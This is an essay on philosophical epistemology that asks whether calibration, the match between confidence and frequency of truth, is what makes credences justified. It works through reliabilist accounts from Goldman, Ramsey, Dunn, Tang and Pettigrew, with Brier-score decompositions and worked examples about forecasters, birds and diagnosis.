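# Calibration as a test of justified belief, in people and in language models

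## Degrees of belief, reliability and calibration

Calibration is agreement between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A set of degrees of belief is calibrated when, for every number x, a share x of the propositions believed to degree x is true. If a calibrated person holds a hundred opinions with 70% confidence, seventy of them are true. Meteorologists use calibration to check probability forecasts, and psychologists use it to look for overconfidence. It also interests philosophers, some of whom hold that beliefs are justified when they come from a reliable source, because calibration seems to be the form reliability takes when belief comes in degrees.

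### Justification and reliable processes

A belief is justified if the person holds it in the way they epistemically ought to, leaving aside considerations such as comfort and advantage. Theories differ on what this requires. A justified belief can be false, as when a careful doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, and a guess can be true without being justified. Having good reasons available is not enough to make a belief justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Arthur, who justifiedly believes two things that together entail a third, but believes the third only because he wishes it were true. His good reasons play no part in that belief, so it seems unjustified.

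Cases like Arthur's suggest that justification depends on what causes a belief. In *What is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) asked which causes make a belief justified. He listed bad ones, including wishful thinking, confused reasoning, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and good ones, including perception, memory, sound reasoning and introspection. The difference, he proposed, is that the bad processes produce error a large part of the time, while the good ones produce beliefs that are generally true. According to the resulting view, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if a reliable belief-forming process produced it. The usual measure of reliability is a truth-ratio, the number of true beliefs a process produces divided by the total number of beliefs it produces.

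Goldman left the required ratio vague because the ordinary notion of justification is vague too, but he said it is below 1, so a justified belief can be false. He also allowed for degrees of justification. Someone who believes they have seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look from 30 yards than after a glimpse from far away, and beliefs formed from distant glimpses are more often wrong. The believer does not have to know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. They can be justified even if they have forgotten the evidence they based it on.

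Good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions, so Goldman required inference to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. He also required the input beliefs to be justified themselves.

Goldman's theory leaves open two questions that matter for what follows. The first is which process to count as producing a belief. For Goldman, a process is a type of operation that turns inputs such as experiences into beliefs, because only a type can have a property like yielding truths 80% of the time. But one belief is the product of many types at once. When Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house, he uses perception, vision, and vision of a maple tree in good light. These types may have different truth-ratios, and it isn't obvious which to use. Philosophers call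 this the generality problem. The second question is what "tendency" means. A tendency to produce truths could be the actual long-run frequency of truths, or it could also include what the process would produce in situations that never arise. Goldman thought ordinary usage did not settle which is meant, and he declined to choose.

### Credences, which are neither true nor false

Describing an opinion only as belief or disbelief leaves out how confident the person is. People are more confident that two and two make four than that the train will be late, and more confident that the train will be late than that they will win the lottery. A credence is a degree of belief, represented by a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true).

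Credences, like beliefs, can be justified or unjustified. Richard Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* (2017) opens with two people who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that about nine in ten of the days that follow days like today have been sunny. Halim is planning a garden party and badly wants good weather. Only Aafira's credence seems justified. A reliabilist would like to say that her process is reliable and his is not, but can't use the truth-ratio to show this. A credence of 0.6 in rain is neither true nor false, even after it rains, so we can't calculate what proportion of a process's credences are true.

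One might count the propositions instead, and call a process reliable when most of the propositions to which it gives credence are true. Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, shows why this fails. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days in our city, yet our process gives each day of next month a credence of 0.51 in rain, and it then happens to rain every day. All the propositions are true, so on this count the process is perfect. But a credence of 0.51 was far too low given what we knew, and the count cannot even register that 0.8 would have been better. There is also a bookkeeping problem. A process that gives 0.6 to rain will normally give 0.4 to no rain, and exactly one of the two is true, which fixes the ratio at one half however good the process is. (Counting only credences above 0.5 would deal with that, though it does nothing for the first problem.)

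Another proposal matches a credence to the share of true beliefs produced by the process behind it, so a credence of 0.6 is justified when it comes from a process that yields true beliefs 60% of the time. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, raises two objections. First, some processes yield only credences and no all-or-nothing beliefs. Second, a process whose beliefs are true only 60% of the time is presumably unreliable, so the proposal would allow justified credences to come from a process whose beliefs are unjustified. Both objections arise because the proposal assesses credences by way of all-or-nothing beliefs. If we instead compare the credence directly with the share of truths, we are measuring calibration.

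The standard illustration is Bas van Fraassen's, which Tang quotes. A weather forecaster announces in the morning that the probability of rain is 0.8. Whether or not it rains that day, the outcome is little evidence of how good the forecaster is. Over a year, though, we can collect all the days on which the forecast was 0.8 and check whether it rained on 80% of them, then do the same for every other probability the forecaster gave. If the shares match the forecasts for every probability, the forecaster was perfectly calibrated that year. A credence-forming process is calibrated in the same sense when, for each credence it produces, the share of propositions given that credence that are true equals the credence.

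In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid defines calibration over a conceptually infinite sequence of rain forecasts. A forecaster's calibration curve plots each forecast probability against the long-run share of the days given that probability on which it rained. The forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal. Dawid mentions that forecasters sometimes call calibration "reliability", but this meteorological usage does not settle whether calibration is the property that reliabilists about justification have in mind.

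### Ramsey's proposal

The idea of judging degrees of belief this way is older than process reliabilism. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed it in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability". He imagined someone who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome from the opinion that it is yellow. If this person will always think the same way about all yellow toadstools, Ramsey argued, their degree of belief should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. He said the same of memory. How confident someone should be in a certain feeling of remembering depends on how often the remembered event really took place when that feeling occurs.

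Ramsey evaluates habits first, then judges particular opinions by the habits that produce them. He says we can praise or blame a habit according to whether the degree of belief it produces is "near or far from the actual proportion in ...". Dunn's *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* takes this passage as the starting point for a calibration theory. Ramsey knew there was a higher standard, which is always to have a true opinion and be certain of it, but he thought that ideal suited God better than human beings.

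Tang argues that Ramsey thereby anticipated both Goldman's theory of justified belief and recent calibration theories of justified credence. He also finds a gap in the toadstool example. The proportion of all yellow toadstools that are unwholesome can differ from the proportion among those the person takes to be yellow. If most of the unwholesome ones are invisible to us, the habit could match the first proportion and still serve us badly. Tang thinks a small amendment fixes this, which is to count only the toadstools the person believes to be yellow. Ramsey's phrase about always thinking the same way contains a bigger restriction. Ramsey asks what number is best for a given habit, and leaves open here whether the person should have had a more discerning habit, such as one that also took account of the shape of the cap.

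### Measuring calibration and accuracy

Few real processes match the frequencies exactly, so a calibration theory needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual one comes out of the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Suppose a process gives credences to N propositions. Write b for the credence in a proposition and v for its truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Then

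Brier score = (1/N) × the sum, over all the propositions, of (v − b)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between credences and truth values. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood.

The Brier score squares the distance between a credence and the outcome because the plain distance rewards exaggeration. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.7. If they report a number q, they expect a plain distance of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is 0.42 when q is 0.7 and only 0.30 when q is 1, so they expect to do better by claiming certainty. The squared distance they expect is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest exactly when q is 0.7. The Brier score, unlike the plain distance, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person expects the best score from reporting the credence they have.

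Now sort the propositions into groups, one for each credence the process uses. For a group with credence b, let n be the number of propositions in it and r the share of them that are true. Dunn gives these two quantities:

Calibration score = the sum, over all the groups, of (n/N) × (r − b)²

Refinement score = the sum, over all the groups, of (n/N) × r(1 − r)

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each credence and the share of truths among claims given that credence. A perfectly calibrated process scores 0. The refinement score depends on how mixed truths and falsehoods are within each group of claims given the same credence. It is 0 when each group contains only truths or only falsehoods, and its worst value is 0.25, when every group is half true and half false. The credences assigned to the groups don't affect the refinement score, so a forecaster who gave credence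 0 to every truth and credence 1 to every falsehood would have a perfect refinement score of 0 and the worst possible calibration score of 1.

Work by Frederick Sanders (1963) and Allan Murphy (in the early 1970s) showed that the Brier score is the sum of the two:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The proof starts with a single group with credence b and truth share r. Each true proposition contributes (1 − b)² and each false one contributes b², so the average is r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b². This expands to r − 2rb + b², which equals (r − b)² + r(1 − r). Averaging over the groups gives the result. It also confirms Ramsey's view in his own example, a habit that always yields the same credence for yellow toadstools. The habit does not affect r, so the Brier score is lowest when b = r.

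Jochen Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general, not only those based on squared errors, split into a calibration term and a term that meteorologists call resolution. Resolution is higher when the forecasts better separate wet days from dry ones. Refinement measures the same thing with the sign reversed, so a lower refinement score means higher resolution.

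A small example shows how the scores can diverge. Three forecasters cover the same ten days, and it rains on five of them. Forecaster A gives a 0.8 probability of rain on five days, four of which are wet, and 0.2 on the other five, one of which is wet. Forecaster B gives 0.5 every day. Forecaster C gives 0.9 where A gives 0.8, and 0.1 where A gives 0.2.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
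|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B has told nobody which days to take an umbrella. B follows what one can call a trivially calibrated rule, announcing the base rate and ignoring the sky. C is slightly overconfident and so does worse than B on calibration, yet C's Brier score is far better than B's. C's fault is also easy to repair. Anyone with the record can read C's 0.9 as 0.8 and C's 0.1 as 0.2, and recover A's forecasts. No relabelling will help with B, whose forecasts are all the same. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point: statistical correction can always fix calibration, but it cannot improve resolution. (The usual measures for language models, expected calibration error and AUROC, keep a similar distinction between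 matching the frequencies and telling right answers from wrong ones.)

Ten days is a short record, and a record is only evidence about the process that produced it. Suppose A's process is exactly calibrated in the long run and the days are independent of one another. The chance of exactly four wet days in five at 0.8 is about 0.41, as is the chance of exactly one wet day in five at 0.2. A would therefore get a perfect calibration score over ten such days only about one time in six. Goldman's unresolved question about tendencies also arises here. Tang describes a counterpart of van Fraassen's forecaster who makes one forecast and then dies, but who would have gone on to forecast just as the original did. A one-day record cannot be calibrated at 0.8. But the single forecast was arguably as justified as the original forecaster's, and if so, the calibration that matters has to include forecasts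 the person would have made.

### Reliability, sufficiency and necessity

The claim that calibration is good does not by itself show that calibration is what makes credences justified. Moving from the first claim to the second involves three separate questions, and a person need not answer them all the same way.

For credences, Dunn identifies reliability with the calibration score, but there are other candidates. Tang sets out one theory on which a good process produces credences that tend to match objective probabilities, and another on which it has a low average Brier score. Over the ten days above, B is more reliable than C if reliability is calibration, but less reliable if it is accuracy.

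Someone who answers yes to the previous question can still deny that calibration suffices for justification. In *What is justified credence?*, Dunn offers an account of when a credence-forming process is reliable, but does not necessarily endorse the further claim that reliability makes a credence justified. Reliability may be one epistemic virtue among several. Reliabilism about ordinary belief already faces a similar dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Laurence BonJour's case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour judges the belief unjustified, and if he is right, a high truth-ratio is not enough for justification. Forecaster B raises a different problem for calibration, because B may have had good evidence about the weather and not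 used it.

The evil demon case is a problem for the view that justification requires calibration. The demon's victim has the same experiences as we do, but in a world where all of them are misleading. Suppose the victim gives a credence of 0.95 to each of many propositions about the objects in front of them, and every one is false. The victim's calibration score is then 0.95², or about 0.90. Many philosophers nevertheless find it hard to say that the victim is any less justified than we are, since the victim's experiences are just like ours. If they are right, justification does not require calibration in the believer's own world, even if reliability is exactly that calibration. Some reliabilists reply by assessing the victim's belief-forming processes in the actual world, where perception does well. Others accept that the victim is not justified, but say the victim is blameless.

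## Arguments from cases that reliability is calibration

Goldman has changed his mind about how to extend reliabilism to credences. According to Dunn, he considered putting calibration in place of the truth-ratio in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), but rejected the idea because someone could be perfectly calibrated by giving the same credence, such as 0.7, to everything. In 2010 he turned to what he called "degree-of-truth-possession", which is how close a person's credences are to the truth. By 2012 he was showing some sympathy for calibration again. (He may not have meant the 2010 proposal as an account of reliability, since he described truth-possession as a notion related to reliability, but Dunn thinks the passage strongly suggests that he did.)

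If a process produces all-or-nothing beliefs and nearly all of them are true, it brings the believer close to the truth, and it also deserves the full confidence the believer places in it. A process that produces credences can have one of these merits without the other, so a reliabilist has to decide which one is reliability. Dunn argues from cases that it is calibration.

### Measuring reliability by closeness to truth

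Dunn first considers a view he rejects, Linear Reliability. On this view, a credence-forming process is more reliable the smaller the average distance between the credences it produces and the truth values of the propositions (1 or 0). The motivation is that a process with a high truth-ratio produces mostly true beliefs, so a reliable credence-forming process should presumably produce high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods. Goldman's proposals about truth-possession all used this plain distance.

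The plain distance rewards exaggeration, as the earlier example of a 0.7 credence in rain showed, and the problem affects almost every credence. A person who accepted Linear Reliability and wanted reliable processes would have to raise every credence above one half to 1 and lower every credence below one half to 0. Michael DePaul had already criticised Goldman along these lines, calling the resulting habit "epistemic swashbuckling".

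Calibration avoids this fault, because someone who is sure that 70% of the propositions are true expects the best calibration score from a credence of 0.7. The Brier score also avoids it, because it is a proper scoring rule. The objection therefore shows only that a defender of closeness to truth should square the distances. Dunn calls the improved view Brier Reliability. On this view, the reliability of a process is the average Brier score of the credences it produces. This is the serious rival to calibration, and Dunn gives two arguments against it.

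### Middling credences

Imagine one process that only ever issues credences of 0.6 and another that only ever issues credences of 0.9. Dunn claims that however reliable the 0.9 process can be, there should be some situation in which the 0.6 process is just as reliable. Brier Reliability rules this out. The scores depend on what share of the propositions are true:

| Share of propositions true | Brier score of the 0.6 process | Brier score of the 0.9 process |
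|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.33 |

When 60% of the propositions are true, the 0.6 process scores 0.24, and no process that gives them all some other single credence could do better. In that sense it is at its best. The 0.9 process is at its best in the same sense when 90% are true, and then it scores 0.09. So the 0.6 process at its best is much less reliable than the 0.9 process at its best. (The 0.6 process would get a lower score, 0.16, if every proposition were true, but any higher credence would then beat it, and 0.16 is still worse than 0.09.)

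Using another measure of closeness won't help. A credence of 0.6 is some distance from the truth whether the proposition is true or false, so any measure that penalises distance will always penalise the 0.6 process.

Dunn uses a comparison with ordinary belief to argue that a process that produces middling credences can be as reliable as one that produces confident ones. Suppose one process produces beliefs of the form "it will be cloudy or over 70 degrees today", and another produces beliefs of the form "it will be cloudy today". The first process's beliefs tell us less about the clouds, but they can be true just as often, and nobody would call the process less reliable for being less informative. A credence of 0.6 in clouds also tells us less than a credence of 0.9, so Dunn thinks we should not call the process that produces it less reliable for that reason either.

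I doubt that this comparison would move anyone who wasn't already on Dunn's side.

The disjunctive beliefs are true as often as the simpler ones, whereas a credence of 0.6 is never as close to a truth as a credence of 0.9. Someone who thinks that reliability is closeness to truth can therefore accept what Dunn says about clouds and still deny that the 0.6 process is as good. Dunn has a better example, a witness who is 60% confident that the assailant had brown hair. This credence could easily be exactly what a brief look in poor light warrants, and a juror might reasonably call it highly justified. But if justification depends on reliability, and reliability is closeness to truth, the witness's credence could never be as justified as a confident identification.

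### Blue jays and cardinals

Dunn's other argument compares three processes for spotting birds. The blue jay process responds to a blue patch in a tree with a credence of 0.95 that a blue jay is there. Few other things in trees are blue, so a jay is there 95% of the time. The cardinal process responds to a red patch with a credence of 0.7 that a cardinal is there. Berries are red too, so a cardinal is there only 70% of the time. The altered blue jay process responds to the same blue patches as the original, and a jay is still there 95% of the time, but it gives a credence of only 0.6.

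| Process | Credence | Share true | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Cardinal | 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Altered blue jay | 0.6 | 95% | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

Dunn thinks the original blue jay process and the cardinal process produce equally justified credences, though he allows that some will disagree. He finds it undeniable that the altered process produces less justified credences than the cardinal process. But the altered process has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21. If a more reliable process gives more justified credences, Brier Reliability implies that 0.6 for the jay is more justified than 0.7 for the cardinal, which he considers absurd.

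The two middle columns of scores explain the result. Blue patches are such good clues that the altered process can misjudge them badly and still be closer to the truth, on average, than any process that relies on red patches alone. The ranking also holds under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the credence given to what turned out to be true. The average penalty is about 0.53 for the altered process and 0.61 for the cardinal process.

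Dunn argues that blaming the absurd result on reliabilism about justification, rather than on Brier Reliability, would refute reliabilism too easily. The standard objections to reliabilism concern the choice of process type, or believers who have no idea how reliable they are. Dunn rules out both difficulties by stipulating that the relevant processes are the ones described and that the person fully understands how they work.

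One could also deny that the result is absurd. Reliabilists already accept that people in unfortunate circumstances may have few justified beliefs, and someone with only red patches to go on may be in such circumstances. Dunn answers that a person can lower a credence to suit a poor clue, which they can't do with an all-or-nothing belief. The best credence the cardinal process could produce, given how it works, is 0.7, while the altered blue jay process could easily produce a better one than 0.6.

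Dunn likens this to the evil demon case, in which the victim seems justified because they respond to their experiences as well as anyone could. The likeness is imperfect because the victim responds well to the evidence but badly by the standard of frequencies, on which the best credence in everything that seems to be there would be 0. The cardinal process does well by both standards, so the bird cases can't show which one makes 0.7 the right credence.

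### Calibration Reliability

Dunn's own proposal, Calibration Reliability, measures the reliability of a process in four steps:

1. Collect all the propositions to which the process has actually given a credence, together with those to which it would give a credence in nearby counterfactual situations.
2. Sort them into groups according to the credence they receive.
3. For each group, take the squared difference between the credence and the share of propositions that are true.
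4. Average these squared differences, weighting each group by its size.

The result is the calibration score, where 0 means perfect reliability. The original blue jay process and the cardinal process both score 0, and the altered process scores 0.1225, so the ranking agrees with Dunn's judgements. A process that only issues credences of 0.6 can also be perfectly reliable.

Dunn includes counterfactual situations because someone's actual record can be good by luck. He imagines a professor who each day lies to the first student who asks him a question, tells the truth to the second, lies to the third, and so on. Jane often asks him questions and believes his answers, and by chance she has always been an even-numbered visitor. All her beliefs from this source are true, but we wouldn't call her way of forming them reliable. If we treat her beliefs as credences of 1, her calibration score on the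 actual record is 0, which is perfect. If we add nearby possible visits in which she arrives at other times, about half the answers are false, and her score becomes (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25. Suppose a more careful classmate has also always been an even-numbered visitor but gives each answer a credence of 0.5. Her actual record scores 0.25, but she is perfectly calibrated over the nearby visits.

Treating belief as credence 1 also lets Dunn recover the ordinary truth-ratio's ranking of processes. A process that produces only full beliefs has a single group, and its score is (r − 1)², where r is the share of those beliefs that are true. Lower scores are better, and the score falls as r rises, so the ranking stays the same, although the gaps between processes change. A process with 90% true beliefs scores 0.01, and one with 80% scores 0.04.

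This agreement somewhat supports reliabilism, but it gives no reason to prefer calibration to the Brier score. The Brier score of a process that produces only credences of 1 is 1 − r, the share of its beliefs that are false, so it ranks the processes in the same order. Dunn says that he treats belief as credence 1 for convenience and makes no claim about how the two are related. His result depends on that choice more than the Brier result does. If we represented belief by a credence of 0.9 instead, a process whose beliefs were all true would have a calibration score of 0.01, worse than the perfect 0 of a process whose beliefs were true 90% of the time. The process that was always right would still have the better Brier score.

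### Do the cases concern reliability or justification?

Dunn judges which credences about the birds are justified, but his conclusion is about which processes are reliable. To connect the two, he needs reliabilism, and he uses a version on which a more reliable process produces more justified credences. But if, as he allows, reliability is only one of several epistemic virtues, another virtue might explain why 0.6 for the jay is less justified than 0.7 for the cardinal, even if the altered process is more reliable.

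Dunn's stipulation about what the person understands may explain the intuition. Someone who knows that a blue patch means a jay 95% of the time, and still gives a credence of 0.6, is ignoring something they know. Nearly every theory of justification implies that this is a mistake, including theories that give reliability no role. If the person instead has no idea how often blue patches are jays, it is much less obvious that their 0.6 is worse than the 0.7 of someone equally ignorant about red patches. A reliabilist may still say that it's worse, but the reader's intuition gives that claim less support.

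Judgements about reliability itself are not clear enough to fill the gap. If all we want is credences near the truth, the altered process serves us better than the cardinal process. Dunn accepts this, and argues that anyone who thinks possessing truth is the only fundamental epistemic good must say the altered process is epistemically better. Dunn concludes that either a more reliable process can be epistemically worse, or possessing truth is not the only fundamental epistemic good.

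One argument for Calibration Reliability doesn't rely on judging which credences are justified. Bayesian theories describe how credences should change in response to evidence, and the traditional version gives credence 1 to every proposition in a person's evidence. Richard Jeffrey's version allows evidence to be less than certain, which raises the question of where these uncertain starting credences come from. Dunn suggests that they might be the outputs of highly reliable processes. If a well-calibrated process of shape recognition gives 0.7 to the proposition that an object is square, then 0.7 is the person's evidence about its shape. Reliability measured by closeness to truth couldn't play this role, because it would favour processes that give extreme credences. Calibration therefore looks better suited to it, though Dunn calls the idea only an interesting thought and doesn't work it out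 in detail.

### Choosing the nearby cases

The professor example shows that some counterfactual cases count, and Dunn gives some guidance about which. We should vary the person's surroundings but not the process, so we consider cases where Jane arrives at other times but not cases where she asks her fellow students instead. We should also keep regularities that are not accidental, such as laws of nature, and let accidental ones vary, such as everyone in a coffee shop being an only child. The professor's habit of alternating is not accidental, but it is an accident that the even-numbered visitors are the ones who hear the truth.

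Dunn admits that the distinction is vague, and small changes to the story make it hard to apply. Suppose Jane has a class that always ends just after another student's, so she is always second in the queue. Her position is now a regular consequence of the timetable. Her way of forming beliefs is perfectly reliable if we hold the timetable fixed, but no better than before if we let the timetable vary.

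Every reliabilist has to choose a set of cases over which to assess a process. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Bob Beddor, 2026) describes two common choices: situations near the believer's own and situations in which conditions are normal for the process. The choice matters more for calibration than for ordinary truth-ratios. With all-or-nothing belief, a process may count as reliable whether it yields truths 90% or 95% of the time. For calibration, changing the frequency changes which credence is right. Suppose half of all red patches appear in the berry season, when 60% of them are cardinals, and the other half appear in the rest of the year, when 80% are. Over the whole year, the cardinal process is perfectly calibrated at 0.7. Over the berry season alone, its calibration score is 0.01 and its credences are too high. The idea of calibration does not determine whether a sighting in October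 should be judged by the season or by the year.

### Closeness to what was achievable

The bird cases do count against applying the same standard of closeness to truth to every process. A defender of closeness can instead compare each process with the best score its clues allow. For a single credence based on red patches, the best possible average Brier score is 0.21, which the cardinal process achieves. For blue patches, the best is 0.0475, but the altered process scores 0.17, which is 0.1225 worse. This difference equals the altered process's calibration score, as the decomposition of the Brier score implies.

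Pettigrew defends a view of this kind in *What is justified credence?*. On his account, a credence is justified if no other credence has much better expected accuracy given its ground. The ground consists of the features of the evidence that the believer actually used. Pettigrew shows that, on any continuous and strictly proper measure of accuracy, this amounts to the credence roughly matching the objective probability of the proposition given the ground. He therefore agrees with the calibration theorist about which credences are justified, but he explains their justification by expected accuracy.

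Pettigrew thinks calibration theories face what he calls the connection problem, because they don't explain why anyone should want their credences to match the frequency of truth. A credence could match many other quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who form a credence in the proposition. He thinks the frequency of truth is special because matching it gives the best expected accuracy. If he is right, Dunn's cases refute Brier Reliability without showing that calibration matters for its own sake.

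The standard could also depend on what the person can do. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, measures reliability by average accuracy over relevantly similar situations, and conjectures that justification requires the best score the agent can achieve on the topic. He is writing about the credences a person has before getting any evidence, but the same standard can be applied to the bird examples. If the observer of red patches can do no better than 0.21, a credence of 0.7 meets the standard. The altered blue jay process fails if the person could have given a higher credence.

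A perfectly calibrated process can fail this standard. Suppose half of the red patches move and all of those are cardinals, while only 40% of the still ones are. An observer who noticed movement could give credences of 1 and 0.4, for an average Brier score of 0.12. If the observer can notice movement, the cardinal process no longer meets Beddor's standard, although at 0.7 it remains perfectly calibrated and so, for Dunn, perfectly reliable. Whether a process meets the standard therefore depends on which other processes count as available to a person, and Tang doubts that a defender of the Brier score can define this satisfactorily.

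## Calibrated rules that seem unjustified

The observer who overlooks whether a red patch is moving is perfectly calibrated, and so are some people who overlook far more. Goldman, several statisticians and later critics have described rules for forming credences that match the frequencies exactly yet seem unjustified. Dunn replies to some of these examples by denying that the rule is calibrated. In the others, he accepts that the rule is calibrated, and therefore reliable, but says that something else is wrong with it.

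### The same credence for everything

Goldman objected to calibration because a person can achieve it by giving every proposition the same credence. Suppose Lisa gives a credence of 0.7 to every proposition she has an opinion about, whatever her evidence, and 70% of those propositions are true. Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call such a person perfectly reliable.

Dunn answers that Lisa's match with the frequencies is probably an accident. Calibration Reliability also depends on nearby situations. If Lisa had considered other propositions, the share of truths would have been different and would not have matched her 0.7. The same would happen once she had formed some new opinions and dropped some old ones.

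This works only when the 70% is an accident. Suppose Lisa uses a quiz machine whose makers arrange for 70% of its statements to be true. A credence of 0.7 in every statement is now calibrated in nearby situations too. That credence seems right if she has never heard of any of the topics, but badly wrong if she knows most of the answers. Her calibration score is 0 in both cases, so her calibration can't explain what is wrong in the second. Giving every statement the same credence can't explain it either, because she does that in the first case too.

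Logic alone can guarantee a stable frequency of truths. Suppose Lisa has a credence in a proposition only if she also has one in its negation. Exactly one of each pair is true, so half of the propositions she has credences in are true in every possible situation, and a credence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. Dunn accepts that this makes her perfectly reliable, and he doesn't find it counterintuitive. He compares her to someone who sees a tiger running towards them in broad daylight and believes only that either there is a tiger running towards them or there isn't. Someone who held only beliefs like that would soon be in trouble, but not because they were unreliable, since they would never be wrong.

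The comparison supports what Dunn says about reliability, but it gives much less support to the idea that reliability makes credences justified. Someone who sees a tiger and believes only "tiger or no tiger" is right to believe that, but should also believe that there is a tiger. If Lisa also sees the tiger clearly, her credence of 0.5 that there is one is itself a mistake.

Her credences also break the rules of probability. If she has considered "P or not P", she gives 0.5 to both it and its negation, although the first is certain to be true and the second certain to be false. Lisa clearly illustrates Beddor's complaint that the existing reliabilist accounts of credence, including Dunn's, all allow people to break the Bayesian rules while having fully justified credences.

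Someone whose opinions come in pairs can be certain that assigning 0.5 throughout will be at least as well calibrated as their current method. Dunn thinks this gives them no compelling reason to switch. Suppose Lisa currently gives 0.8 to one member of each pair and 0.2 to the other. If she is sure that 80% of the propositions in the first group are true, she already expects a perfect calibration score of 0. But if she thinks the share is equally likely to be 75% or 85%, her expected score is 0.0025, while the trivial rule guarantees 0, so she would switch if she cared only about calibration. Dunn's better answer is that switching would worsen her expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25, because she would no longer separate truths from falsehoods at all.

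Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?*, concludes from the rule of 0.5 that calibration is "too easy to come by" to be what credences aim at. He adds that someone with opinions only about one proposition and its negation can't be perfectly calibrated at 0.99 and 0.01, even if the proposition is true. (Their calibration score would be only 0.0001 away from perfect, but a credence of 0.5 in both would be perfectly calibrated.) The point about 0.99 doesn't affect Dunn, because he assesses a process over many cases, where a credence of 0.99 can match the frequency exactly. The objection that calibration is too easy still applies to him.

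### Ignoring today's weather

A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20% of days in her city announces a 20% chance of rain every morning, without looking at the latest data. Tang takes this example from the statistical literature, where Murphy and Winkler had pointed out by 1977 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster need not be informative. The forecaster's predictions don't match the frequency of rain by accident, because 20% is a fact about the climate. Dunn therefore can't use nearby situations to deny that she is reliable.

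Tang argues that calibration doesn't suffice for justification. Suppose we assign a credence of 0.2 to rain on Wednesday, knowing only the long-run rate. That credence may well be justified. If we then get strong evidence of rain and ignore it, our credence stays the same and the process that produced it is as well calibrated as before, yet the credence no longer seems justified. Most epistemologists think that new evidence can defeat an existing justification. If calibration were enough, evidence that a calibrated process ignores could never do this.

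Some readers may still feel that 0.2 is at least better than 0.1, and Tang is willing to grant this. He explains it by saying that calibration is, other things being equal, a good feature of a credence-forming process, though it isn't enough for justification. He also allows that there may be a lax sense of "justified" in which any credence from a calibrated process qualifies. But comparing 0.2 with 0.1 is a poor test of whether calibration makes a credence better. The evidence we ignored pointed to rain, so 0.2 is closer than 0.1 to what the evidence supported. If it had pointed strongly against rain, 0.1 would seem the better credence, even though the long-run rate would still be 20%.

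A calibration theorist might describe the forecaster's process more narrowly, as announcing 0.2 on mornings when the data point strongly to rain. It rains on most of those days, so the narrower process is badly calibrated. But the data play no part in what she does, and if we may describe a process using features it doesn't respond to, we can find fault with almost anyone. For example, the cardinal process gives 0.7 on occasions when the red patch is a berry, and the patch is never a cardinal on those occasions. To rule this out, the theorist would need something other than calibration to decide which unused evidence counts against a person.

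Pettigrew handles ignored evidence by separating two kinds of justification. A credence is doxastically justified if it fits the ground the person actually used, and propositionally justified if it fits the most inclusive ground they have. If the forecaster has seen the data and set them aside, her 0.2 is justified doxastically but not propositionally. This explains why she seems justified in one way and unjustified in another. It won't satisfy Tang, though, because doxastic justification is supposed to depend on whether she holds the credence as she ought to, and the complaint was that someone who sets aside the morning's data fails to do so.

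### Broken fingers and burglars

Dunn raises objections to his own view with examples that compare two calibrated, or nearly calibrated, processes, one of which is plainly more useful. In one example, 100 patients each have a swollen finger, and 70 of the fingers are broken. One diagnostic process uses only swelling and yields a credence of 0.7 that any given patient's finger is broken. Another also uses pain. Of the 50 patients with little pain, 25 have a break, so the process yields a credence of 0.5 for each of them. Of the 50 in a lot of pain, 45 have a break, so it yields 0.9.

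Dunn's other example is about a security system. One alarm responds to a certain sound with a credence of 0.6 that there is a burglar, and there is a burglar 60% of the time. Another responds to a certain shadow with a credence of 0.96, and there is a burglar 95% of the time.

| Process | Credence | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling alone | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
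| Swelling and pain | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sound | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Shadow | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.0475 | 0.0476 |

Any doctor would rather diagnose by swelling and pain, even though the two diagnostic processes have the same calibration score. Anyone designing a security system would choose the shadow alarm, even though it is very slightly less reliable than the other alarm by Dunn's measure. Dunn notes that this holds only if the shadow alarm doesn't miss many more burglars than the other.

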